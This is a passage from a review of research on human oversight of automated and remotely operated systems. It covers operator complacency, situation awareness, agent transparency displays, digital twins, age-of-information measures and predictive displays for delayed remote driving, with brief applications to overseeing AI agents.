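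The same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977. The operators also cut back the emergency pumps because the water level was rising. They were luckier, because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants how to respond. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions, so the Three Mile Island crew had never seen the water level rise while the pressure fell.

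A sensor on the valve would have fixed the mismatch between the light and the valve, but the water level would still have been misleading. Software can have the same fault as the light. If a dashboard marks an e-mail as sent when an agent issues the command, without waiting for the mail server's reply, the overseer knows only that the command was issued and has to assume the result.

### Bainbridge's ironies

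In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. In practice, operators have to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and Bainbridge explains why people who no longer run a process are badly prepared for both.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After months of monitoring the automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The takeover also happens when the process needs unusual actions.

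Operators also need a current picture of the process in their heads. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this, and so decides with very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge says that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings regularly to keep their attention on the display, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

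Even an attentive overseer may be unable to check a computer's decisions, a job Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Designers often install a computer because it can consider more factors than a person can, and faster. The overseer cannot repeat that work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement is a weak check if the designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task.

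Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a tank might have a leak that grows by one litre a minute every hour. A controller keeps the level constant by letting in more water, but it can add at most ten extra litres a minute. After ten hours it reaches that limit and the level starts to fall, by which time the leak is already large. The level gauge is accurate throughout, but the early sign of the leak is the increasing amount of water the controller adds. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor the process for unusual movements and fail obviously.

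Her other remedies have drawbacks. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so simulator training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in real work.

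Advice from a computer does not necessarily help either. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's output. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

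### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Testing Bainbridge's account of the operator's mental picture required a definition, which the American engineer Mica Endsley supplied in 1988. She defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant things around you, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do in the near future. Researchers commonly measure it by freezing a simulation and questioning the participant.

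At Three Mile Island, the crew had many of the facts needed for the first level. They knew that the water level was high, the pressure was low and the drain pipe was hot. They failed at the second level because they did not recognise these as signs of a leak, so they could not foresee that the water would no longer cover the core. Adding readings to a display helps only with the first level.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on how automation affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. The five conditions ranged from the participant deciding alone to the program deciding everything. The program then failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

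After the failure, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. The loss was in understanding rather than perception, which suggests that people saw the information but didn't work out what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People have to compare the alternatives when they choose a route themselves, but can skip the comparison when they watch a program choose.

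The effects of automation also depend on which part of the work it takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people tried various combinations in a simulation that included several automation failures. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Later researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

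Merat (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" Concept in Automated Driving*, reports a working group's attempt to define the term for cars. Drivers are in the loop when they steer and watch the road, on the loop when they let the car steer but keep watching, and out of the loop when they have stopped watching. A driver can therefore leave the loop without any change in the automation. Merat also cautions that writers had used the term liberally and made some common claims about vehicle automation without concrete evidence.

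Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to real control rooms. After twenty years of experiments in realistic simulators of complex industrial processes, they report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people perform. Licensed operators work in crews and know their plant in depth, whereas many laboratory participants learned their task that day. These differences weaken any precise prediction from the laboratory results, but they are no reason to dismiss the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators were licensed.

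### Why people stop checking

In this research, complacency means checking automation less than its error rate calls for. It results in overreliance when the person accepts output that is wrong. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues raised this problem for advanced cockpits, where automation may leave pilots less aware of the system and less able to return to manual control.

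Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave the best-known demonstration of complacency in 1993. Their participants flew a simplified simulator in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine fault the system missed. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults. Complacency therefore depended on both constant reliability and other tasks that competed for attention.

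People drift into checking less because each error takes so long to find. If one reading in a thousand is wrong and a check takes ten seconds, an overseer spends nearly three hours checking for every error found. With other tasks waiting, checking less is a sensible use of time until an error is serious enough to outweigh the hours saved. More reliable automation adds to the incentive to check less, because rarer errors take even longer to find.

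Automating less of a task may not prevent complacency. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that did progressively more of a supervisory control task. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but only the most automated aid made it harder for people to return to manual work. Complacency appeared with all three, so keeping people involved protected their skills without making them check the aid's advice.

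In their second experiment, people who followed wrong advice did so in different ways. Some did not check all the information that would have exposed the error. Others checked it and discounted it, as Zewe did with the hot drain pipe. Still others looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. More information on the display could help only the first group, and only if they looked at it. Experiencing a failure of the aid also affected people more than a period in which it worked well.

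### Showing an agent's reasons and predictions

A status display shows the condition of a machine. An agent that recommends plans has goals and reasons as well, and the overseer may need to know them to judge a recommendation. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted Endsley's three levels to decide what such an agent should display:

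1. Its current state, goals and intended actions.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
3. Its projection of what will happen, with the uncertainty of that projection.

Suppose an agent recommends sending a drone to inspect a boat. At the first level, the display shows which drone will go and where. At the second, it also shows that the agent chose this drone for its speed and rejected another that was low on fuel. At the third, it adds that the drone should arrive in six minutes but that the wind forecast is unreliable. The second and third levels let an overseer find problems that the first alone would not reveal. An overseer who knows that the boat is about to leave can use the arrival time to reject the plan, and one who knows that the rejected drone has just refuelled can see that the agent used old data.

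Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant worked with three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added projections and uncertainty.

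Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent, with no increase in response time or workload. In the Army's experiments in this programme, people with a more transparent agent were better at accepting its correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems. Each display in Mercado's experiment kept everything from the one before, so designers cannot tell whether the third display's benefit came from the projections, the uncertainty information, or the two together.

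The improvement in rejections matters more than the rise in trust. In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good. An overseer accepts 90% of the good plans and rejects 40% of the bad ones, making 850 correct decisions. A new display then raises only trust, so the overseer accepts 98% of the good plans and rejects 20% of the bad ones. Correct decisions rise to 902, but the overseer stops only 20 bad plans instead of 40, a decline that would be missed by anyone who measured only trust or overall accuracy.

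Adding more detail to a display can also undo a benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied people who guided a simulated convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes. About a third of its suggestions were wrong. When participants had little other information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept a bad suggestion. But when the display also showed how old the agent's information was, they again accepted bad suggestions more often.

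This result suggests that showing the age of data on the screen does not by itself solve the problem of stale data. The age is useful only to someone who knows how quickly the situation changes. After two hours, a report of a blocked bridge is probably still accurate, but a report of fog may not be. Participants who could not make that judgement had more to interpret and no better basis for deciding. An expiry time, or a warning when the data is too old for the decision at hand, would spare them that interpretation, but designers would need to know the right limit.

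### Robot swarms with late or limited data

A person who supervises a robot swarm may lack the current information that the Army participants had about their vehicles. In a swarm, many simple robots follow local rules, such as keeping a set distance from their neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these interactions. The operator gives the group occasional commands, which combines remote control with oversight.

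A robot swarm needs time to settle into a new formation after a command. If the operator gives another command too early, it can break up a formation that would have settled without help. A communication delay makes this more likely, since a swarm that still looks disordered to the operator may already have settled. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had people direct a simulated swarm that searched for targets. Successful operators learned to leave the swarm alone for a while before intervening, a habit the researchers called neglect benevolence. It resembles move-and-wait, except that the operator waits for the robots to finish reacting to each other as well as for the signal.

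The experiment also found that the delay harmed performance less when operators had a predictive display than when they didn't. The display helped by estimating the swarm's present state from the robots' rules and the commands already sent, which lets the operator see whether the robots have probably settled and whether another command is necessary. This can work because the rules are simple and available to the computer.

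A second experiment by the same group limited the amount of data instead of delaying it. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (2012), Nunnally, Walker and colleagues gave operators one of three bandwidths for a similar search task. Operators did poorly with the lowest bandwidth and well with the highest. They also did well with the middle one, because the display combined the robots' data into a summary of the whole swarm. Operators apparently needed only the swarm's overall position and spread to steer it.

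Whether a summary is enough depends on what the overseer has to decide. Suppose 49 robots are in the right place and one is 100 metres away. The average position of the 50 is off by only 2 metres, too little to affect where the operator sends the group next. An operator who has to find lost robots would need to see each robot's position.

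## Local models and digital twins of remote machines, 2000s to 2026

The predictor displays of the 1990s worked best while the arm touched nothing, because a model of the arm alone cannot predict what happens on contact. From the 2000s, engineers added models of the objects around the arm, so that an operator could push against a distant surface and feel its resistance without waiting for a signal to return. Many engineers now call such models digital twins. The experiments in this section concern direct control of a remote machine, but they matter for oversight because they show how a model drifts from the real system and what can go wrong when engineers bring the two back into agreement.

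### How model-mediated teleoperation works

Many remote-control systems use a haptic device, a powered handle that pushes against the operator's hand to reproduce the forces on the robot. A delay makes this difficult. If the robot touches a wall and the force takes half a second to reach the handle, the operator keeps pushing for that half second, then feels a sudden kick and pulls back. The handle is still pushing when the robot leaves the wall, and the robot can end up bouncing against the wall repeatedly.

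Model-mediated teleoperation, the subject of an early paper called *Model Mediated Telemanipulation*, avoids this by calculating the force at the operator's end:

1. Sensors on the robot record positions and forces as it touches its surroundings.
2. A computer beside the robot fits a simple model to the readings, such as a flat surface with a certain position and stiffness. It sends the operator only the few numbers that describe this model.
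3. A computer beside the operator uses the numbers to build a virtual surface. When the operator's hand reaches that surface, the handle pushes back immediately.
4. The operator's movements travel to the robot, which repeats them on the real surface.
5. Later readings correct the numbers.

The simplest model treats the surface as a spring, so the force equals the stiffness multiplied by how far the surface is pressed in. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, pressing in 1 centimetre produces 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) points out that the operator can feel this force before the robot has applied it. A predictor display works similarly for sight, showing the robot's expected movement before the robot has made it.

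A robot that relies on touch can't model a surface until it makes contact. Willaert, Bohg and colleagues (2012) used cameras to estimate the position and angle of the small patch of surface the robot was about to touch, so the operator could feel the patch before the robot reached it. But a camera image usually shows little about stiffness, which the robot still has to measure by pressing.

### When the object moves or the stiffness is wrong

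If someone moves the wall 2 centimetres away from the robot, the operator still feels firm contact, but the real tool touches nothing. If the wall moves 2 centimetres closer, a robot that copies the operator's hand movements tries to reach a point inside the wall. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, this adds 10 newtons of force that the operator does not feel.

A wrong stiffness in the model causes a similar error even when the surface stays in place. An operator who wants to press with 5 newtons pushes until the handle pushes back that hard. If the model's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the hand travels 5 centimetres past the surface. A robot that copied this movement on a real surface with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre would press with 25 newtons.

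In the experiment in *Toward QoE-Driven Dynamic Control Scheme Switching for Time-Delayed Teleoperation Systems* (2017), the local model started with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, before the robot first touched a soft object. The stiffness estimate then overshot at the start of every contact because the estimation was unstable at that point. The forces on the handle and the robot also differed, which can mislead the operator about how soft the object is. The object became stiffer as the robot compressed it, which the model could not capture because it treated the object as a simple spring with a single stiffness value.

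Correcting the model can itself disturb the operator. For example, an update might move the virtual surface 1 centimetre towards the operator's hand while the tool is resting on it. The handle would suddenly push with an extra 5 newtons, the hand would jerk back, and the system would send that movement to the robot as a command. Kroep, Makridis and colleagues (2025) call this the model jump effect in *Utilizing Operator Intent for Haptic Teleoperation Under High Latencies*.

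Engineers have tried delaying updates to the local model, warning the operator before an update, and limiting the robot's force and speed. Delaying an update until the operator lets go avoids a jolt, but in the meantime the operator works with a model that the computer could already have corrected.

### Designing for mismatch at Delft

Kroep and colleagues at Delft University of Technology assume that a model of a changing scene will always be partly wrong. Measurements contain noise, the simulation simplifies the physics, and people at the remote site do things no model predicts. Delay amplifies these errors. The researchers therefore designed the robot's controller to carry out what the operator intended even when the model doesn't match the scene.

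In their demonstration, an operator in the Netherlands used a haptic device to draw on a whiteboard in India, 8,000 kilometres away, while a person there slid the board along rails. The round trip averaged 179 milliseconds. The board moved at about 0.8 metres per second, so it could travel 14 centimetres between the camera recording its position and the robot making a stroke based on that position.

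When the operator's marker is near the virtual board, the controller preserves its position relative to the board. If the operator draws 10 centimetres from the edge of the virtual board, the robot draws 10 centimetres from the edge of the real one, wherever it now is. Far from the board, the robot follows the hand's absolute position. In between, the controller blends the two:

robot's position = α × operator's position + (1 − α) × board-relative position

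The weight α rises smoothly from 0 at the board to 1 further away, so the controller shifts the robot's path while the marker is in the air, where the operator is unlikely to notice.

This works only if the computer beside the robot has an up-to-date measurement of the board. When the researchers replaced the operator with a preprogrammed drawing, network delay had only a minor effect on the accuracy of the copy, but a delay in measuring the board's position beside the robot had a large effect.

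Twenty people then tried the system and rated it on seven-point scales. With a stationary board, they felt more in control watching the local graphics and often slowed down watching the delayed video. But they rated the video higher for immersion and for how well the finished drawing matched what they had seen.

Next, the researchers kept the board moving, added one second of delay and showed participants only the local graphics. The new controller raised ratings by about three points. Participants noticed no difference in control or immersion while they drew, but when they saw the finished drawings, they discovered that those made without the controller deviated badly from what they had intended.

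The graphics responded just as smoothly when the robot was ruining the drawing as when it was copying it well, so a feeling of control was no evidence that the task was succeeding. Anyone who oversees a machine through a twin could be misled in the same way. The solution also required the designers to know the operator's intention in advance. With a drawing, the position of the line on the board obviously matters most, but many tasks have no such simple rule.

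A second Delft system shows the operator real images and predicts only the force they feel. Kroep, Coppens and colleagues (2025) chose this combination in *Breaking the Latency Barrier* because people tolerate more delay in what they see than in what they feel, and because realistic graphics are harder to produce than forces. The operator's computer can also postpone model updates while the operator is touching something.

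Seventeen people drew on a moving board with various delays. They noticed delayed force feedback almost immediately, and delays above 5 milliseconds made control worse. They did not notice an extra 75 milliseconds of network delay in the video, which brought the total delay from hand to screen to 133 milliseconds. With 200 milliseconds added, most found the system unusable. Live video shows the operator what the robot is actually doing, but it suits this kind of work only on fairly fast links.

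### What makes a model a digital twin

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as one that must be continually updated with data from the real system, make predictions and inform decisions, with information flowing both ways between the two. The National Academies adapted this definition from one published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

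The whiteboard model qualifies as a digital twin because measurements from India update its position, a physics engine calculates what the operator should feel, and the operator's strokes on the virtual board determine what the robot does to the real one. MIT's line figure from the 1980s does not qualify, because it followed the operator's commands without being corrected by measurements.

Two programs maintain the connection in the Delft design. A synchroniser at the operator's end updates the twin with late measurements, keeping it as up to date as the link allows. A controller at the robot's end compares the twin the operator was using with the robot's current surroundings and adjusts the commands for any changes.

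The National Academies find that the most detailed trusted models are often too slow for the decisions they are meant to support. One remedy is a simpler model that is accurate about the quantities relevant to the decision but may be inaccurate about others. The Delft team similarly chose a fast physics engine over an exact one. However, a twin simplified for one decision may mislead someone making another. The whiteboard twin, for example, could not show an overseer that one of the arm's motors was overheating.

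The National Academies want designers to first define a twin's intended use and the person's role, then decide which data the twin needs, how often it needs them, and how much uncertainty is acceptable. They think how to show people a twin's uncertainty is still an unsolved problem.

### A surgical twin for communication outages

A twin is especially useful when the link fails completely. Wang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication*, built one for the da Vinci, a robot whose instruments a surgeon moves from a console. While the link works, each command goes to both the real robot and the twin. When it fails:

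1. The real robot stops, and the camera picture on the operator's screen freezes.
2. The twin's instrument appears on top of the frozen picture, and the operator continues working with it.
3. The computer stores each movement in a buffer, a queue of commands waiting for the robot.
4. When the link returns, the robot carries out the stored movements at twice their original speed, which the computer achieves by skipping every other entry.

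The operator can keep working during the replay, which adds new movements to the end of the queue. Each second, the robot completes two seconds of stored movement and the operator adds one, so the backlog shrinks by one second. Catching up therefore takes as long as the outage lasted.

Eight engineering students tested the twin on peg transfer, a standard surgical training exercise, by moving three pegs across a board and back. The link repeatedly worked for an average of 3.2 seconds, then failed for an average of 0.8 seconds. In the comparison condition, the controls locked during each outage. Because of a technical problem, the version they tested could not accept new movements or show the twin during the replay.

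The students took an average of 137 seconds with the twin and 179 seconds without it. The average reduction in each student's time was 23.6%, which was statistically significant, but individual reductions ranged from 2% to 46.5%. The students also reported a lower workload with the twin, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The average saving was larger than the 20% of the time that the link was down. Wang and colleagues suggest that locked controls also interrupted the students' movements, so they needed a moment to resume. The researchers do not report the order in which the students tried the two conditions, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also do not report how many pegs the students dropped, so the study does not show whether the faster work was also safer.

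The scene was also easy for the twin to predict because the board stayed still and each peg had a hollow that encouraged people to grip it in the same place. If the virtual gripper closed near a peg, the software treated the peg as held. The screen could therefore show a successful grasp even when the real gripper would miss the peg as it replayed the movement.

After an outage, engineers can bring a twin and a robot back into agreement by having the robot replay the operator's stored movements until it catches up with the twin, or by resetting the twin to match the robot. Replay suits a difference caused by the operator's own commands, because the operator wants those movements to happen, but not one caused by a change at the remote site. If a patient moves during the outage, the robot will replay movements aimed at tissue that is now somewhere else, and it will do so at double speed, which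 leaves half the usual time to stop it.

Wang and colleagues point out that the robot never chooses an action for itself during replay. The movements are all the surgeon's, but the surgeon may no longer want them by the time the robot makes them. The researchers designed the method for short outages and fairly static scenes, and propose that later versions adjust the stored movements to the real surroundings before carrying them out. Approving an AI-made plan after a rehearsal on a twin has the same weakness if the real system changes before the plan runs.

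### A second twin beside the robot

An operator's twin can miss a change at the remote site because it has not been programmed to detect it. *RoboTwin* (Yelchuri, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that addresses this with two twins. The operator works with one and feels its forces immediately. The other runs beside the real robot, where it can use fresh camera data.

Commands pass through both twins. The operator's twin sends the target position of the robot's tool and whether its gripper should be open. The second twin calculates the joint movements needed to reach that position and sends them to the robot. Because commands reach the second twin before the robot, it can also block or change an unsafe command without waiting for the operator.

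Information travels back to the operator in compressed form. An image-recognition program identifies familiar objects and sends their coordinates, which the operator's twin uses to draw them. For unfamiliar objects, the computer beside the robot compares the colour and depth in the real camera's picture with those in a virtual camera's picture of the twin. It removes small differences that are probably noise and sends the rest as a cloud of points. For example, an instrument newly placed on the table appears on the operator's screen as an unlabelled shape.

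Sending the coordinates of known objects took 600 packets of 46 bytes, compared with 17,500 packets of 1,500 bytes for the conventional approach. The software sends less data by leaving out whatever it classifies as already correct in the operator's twin, so if the classification is wrong, the operator doesn't receive the update. Yelchuri and colleagues report that the recognition program can fail when the robot blocks the camera's view, or when an object is too close to the camera or near the edge of the scene. An unchanged display can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the program failed to detect a change.

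Seventeen people used the robot to trace a printed spiral, with round-trip delays of 1 and 100 milliseconds. They reported less workload with the twin than with video at both delays. The sample drawings also look steadier with the twin, but Yelchuri and colleagues report neither tracing errors across the group nor a statistical test. The experiment did not test whether the second twin's safety checks would stop a dangerous command.

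### Measuring how out of date a model is

Engineers who design such links need a number for how stale the operator's information is. The usual measure is the age of information:

age of information = time now − time when the newest received update was generated

A message generated at 9:00 and received at 9:02 is already two minutes old. The receiver's information keeps aging until a newer message arrives, even if nothing has changed.

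Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that counts only the time during which the receiver is wrong. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) writes it in this form:

age of incorrect information = δ × (time now − time when the estimate last became wrong)

Here δ is 1 while the estimate is wrong and 0 while it is right. Take an AI agent that finishes its work at 9:00 and reports that it is waiting for instructions. It stays idle for 50 minutes, until a scheduled job starts it again. If messages arrive immediately and the overseer believes the latest one, the two measures behave as follows:

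| Time | What has happened | Age of information | Age of incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reports that it is waiting | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 9:50 | It has been idle the whole time | 50 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 9:55 | It has been working since 9:50 | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10:00 | It correctly reports its new work | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

The two measures differ more when a report is false. If the agent had reported at 10:00 that it was still waiting, the age of information would have dropped to zero, but the age of incorrect information would have been 10 minutes and rising.

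An overseer can calculate the first measure from a timestamp. The second requires knowing the truth, which the overseer doesn't, so it is mainly useful to designers who can later compare the overseer's information with a complete record. Maatouk and colleagues found that constant updates minimise both measures if the sender can transmit without limit. The choice between the measures matters when updates are limited, for example by battery power. A person's time for reading reports is also limited, which is a reason to prioritise updates that correct the person's mistaken beliefs.

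Neither measure shows how large an error is. In *K-AoI*, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimate the error as a distance by multiplying the age of information by the speed of the robot's hand. If the information is 200 milliseconds old, the error is about 100 millimetres when the hand moves at 500 millimetres per second, and zero when it is still. This uses the dead-reckoning calculation as a measure of quality, with the same assumption that speed and direction stay constant during the delay.

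The researchers tested it on a six-jointed arm and its twin under seven simulated network conditions, from an ideal link to a satellite connection. In each of 11 trials, an operator used sliders to swing two of the twin's joints back and forth at a fixed rhythm. On the ideal link, 95% of distance readings were below 31 millimetres, compared with 393 millimetres on the satellite link. Age and distance were only weakly related on the satellite link, with a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Long delays often occurred while the arm was barely moving, so age alone would have overstated the problem.

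Nobody tested whether K-AoI predicts how well people perform. The operator followed a set pattern, and Tian and colleagues measured neither task errors nor the operator's ability to notice a mismatch. They also calculated age from when each message arrived instead of when the sender generated it. A message that took half a second to arrive therefore counted as new on arrival, so the reported distances are too small when transmission is slow.

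For a software agent, a designer could use its usual rate of actions instead of a speed in millimetres per second, and multiply that rate by the age of its last report. A 50-minute-old report would leave up to 600 unseen actions if the agent acts every five seconds, and none if it is known to be idle. Reading a file and deleting one would still count equally, so the designer would also have to weight each action by the harm it could do.

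## Experiments on which predictions help remote drivers, 2010s to 2026

A predictor display can be accurate without helping the driver, so engineers have to test displays on people. Since the 2010s researchers have done this with rovers, trucks and cars, mostly by comparing a predictor with plain delayed video. The participants steered the vehicles themselves, so the results are evidence about remote control. Some trials also compared different kinds of information about the same delayed machine. People who design displays for overseers similarly have to choose which information to show.

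### Two displays for a lunar rover

Matheson, Donmez and colleagues ran a trial for a planned lunar rover in *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*. Twelve students drove a real rover through an obstacle course, which they saw only through the rover's camera. A computer delayed the video by 3 seconds. The students drove with delayed video alone, with each of two predictive displays, and with live video.

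Both displays used the driver's recent commands to estimate the rover's current position. The "avatar" display drew a green outline of the rover at that position on the delayed picture, with white outlines behind it for the previous 3 seconds. The "projected" display cropped and stretched the delayed picture to approximate the view from the rover's estimated position. This worked well on straight sections but distorted the scene in sharp turns, and drivers had to slow down to let the picture catch up.

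Both displays made the students significantly faster than delayed video alone. They closed at least half the gap between the median times with delayed and live video. Everyone drove with live video last, after the most practice, so the true gap was probably smaller and the displays may have closed a larger share of it.

The displays did not make the driving more precise. The researchers found no trend in collisions, and the students passed obstacles at similar distances in all three delayed conditions. The students reported less mental demand and frustration with the projected display than with delayed video, and even less with the avatar.

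The software assumed that the rover obeyed every command and drove on flat ground, and Matheson and colleagues consider the flat-ground assumption the main weakness of both displays. Each new picture restarted the prediction, so errors could not build up from one picture to the next, but they could still be large at high speed. The planned rover could reach 20 kilometres per hour and would cover about 17 metres during the 3-second delay. If its wheels lost 10% of their motion to slip, the outline would be about 1.7 metres too far ahead.

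Designers of remotely driven road vehicles also had to choose between drawing over the old picture and computing a new one. Chucholowski (2013), in *Evaluation of Display Methods for Teleoperation of Road Vehicles*, compared two predictive displays and found that the one that took less work to build sometimes worked better. A computed view also has gaps where the camera never filmed the scene. Brudnak, in *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation*, lists "void filling" among the features added to one such display.

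More recent systems use learned models to generate the whole future picture. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, their developers mostly worked in structured environments and did not measure how accurate the pictures stay over time in delayed driving. Measuring this matters because a generated stretch of road may look as real as a filmed one, unlike a green outline, which a driver can see is a drawing.

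### A more accurate heading for a fast truck

At higher speeds, a shorter delay can impair driving as much as a longer one does at low speeds. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues asked 19 people to drive a simulated military truck along an 810-metre track as fast as possible while staying as close as possible to the centreline. The round-trip delay was about 0.9 seconds, during which the truck travelled 11 to 12 metres at its average speed.

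The drivers saw the view from the truck's predicted position, which the researchers calculated in two ways. The first predictor contained no model of the truck. It updated its estimate of each quantity, such as speed or heading, by this rule:

rate of change of the estimate = last reported rate of change + λ × (last measurement − estimate at the time of that measurement)

The first term assumes that the truck is still doing what it last reported. The second uses the late measurement to correct the estimate, as the Kalman filter does. A larger λ corrects errors faster but makes the estimate overshoot more. Engineers can use this predictor on almost any vehicle, but when the driver starts to turn, the prediction cannot reflect the turn until the truck's report of it arrives.

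The second predictor changed only the heading. It averaged the model-free heading with one calculated directly from the driver's steering commands, using a simple model of how the truck steers. The researchers had noticed in a pilot study that drivers were most sensitive to errors in heading. A heading error of 5 degrees moves a point 50 metres ahead more than 4 metres to the side. In earlier tests without a driver, the blended heading was more accurate than the model-free one.

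The table shows averages across all 19 drivers under a constant delay. The researchers measured accuracy as the area between the truck's path and the centreline, and the table gives that area divided by the length of the track.

| | No delay | Delay, no prediction | Delay, model-free | Delay, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 60.1 s | 63.4 s | 62.8 s | 61.8 s |
| Average distance from centreline | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
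| Average steering angle | 36.6° | 44.7° | 39.6° | 39.0° |

The model-free predictor helped on all three measures, and the blended one helped significantly more. Neither restored the performance people had without delay. One reason may be that the researchers tuned the predictors of the truck's motion to make up for only half of the 0.6-second delay in the truck's reports.

Results were similar when the delay varied, but it varied by less than a tenth of its average, so the trial does not show what happens on a very erratic link. The researchers also left out two people who still struggled after an hour's training, especially when they drove with delay and no prediction. Including them might have made the predictors look more useful.

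Drivers in this trial did better with the more accurate heading, which is the closest that driving studies come to evidence on the effect of prediction error. But the blended heading also responded to the steering wheel sooner, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the quicker response and how much from the smaller error.

### Short delays on city streets

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) reports a trial in city traffic and summarises six earlier ones, led by Brudnak, Davis, Dybvik, Graf, Prakash and Sharma:

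| Trial | Size | Delay | Effect of the predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brudnak | 5 runs per condition | 0.5 s | Speed 9% below the no-delay level instead of 30%; path deviation 60% above it instead of 148% |
| Davis | 10 people | 0.7 s, fixed or varying | Higher speed and better lane keeping |
| Dybvik | 57 people | 0.7 s | 20% better precision steering; no significant fall in workload |
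| Graf | 32 people | 0.4 s | Fewer cones hit when changing lanes; drivers stopped further from a stop line |
| Prakash | 5 people | 0.07–0.15 s | Smaller path deviation at 10 km/h |
| Sharma | 5 people | 0.5 s | Higher speed and better lane keeping |

Most of the trials tested how well people followed a path, and only Sharma's included another vehicle. In the 2025 trial, 29 students drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and oncoming cars. They drove under three conditions: a 50-millisecond delay, a 150-millisecond delay, and a 150-millisecond delay with a predictive display. The longer delay is typical of 4G and 5G networks. The display extended the car's outline by the distance the car would travel during the delay, which is 1.5 metres at 10 metres per second.

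The display had no significant effect on completion time, navigation errors or workload. Tripling the delay had no significant effect on them either, so the display had little to improve. Three drives ended in a crash in each of the 150-millisecond conditions and none did at 50 milliseconds, but that is too few to support a conclusion. The students still gave the display moderately good ratings, between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether it helped them.

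In two situations the drivers braked harder with the display than they had with the 50-millisecond delay. When they turned left across oncoming traffic, their hardest braking was 2.2 times as strong. When a car in front stopped suddenly, it was 1.45 times as strong, although in a similar situation it was weaker. The researchers suggest that the drivers braked harder on left turns because the predicted outline disappears while the car is stopped, waiting to turn. When the outline reappears as the car moves off, it makes the car seem further into the road than the driver intended. The trial compared many situations, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

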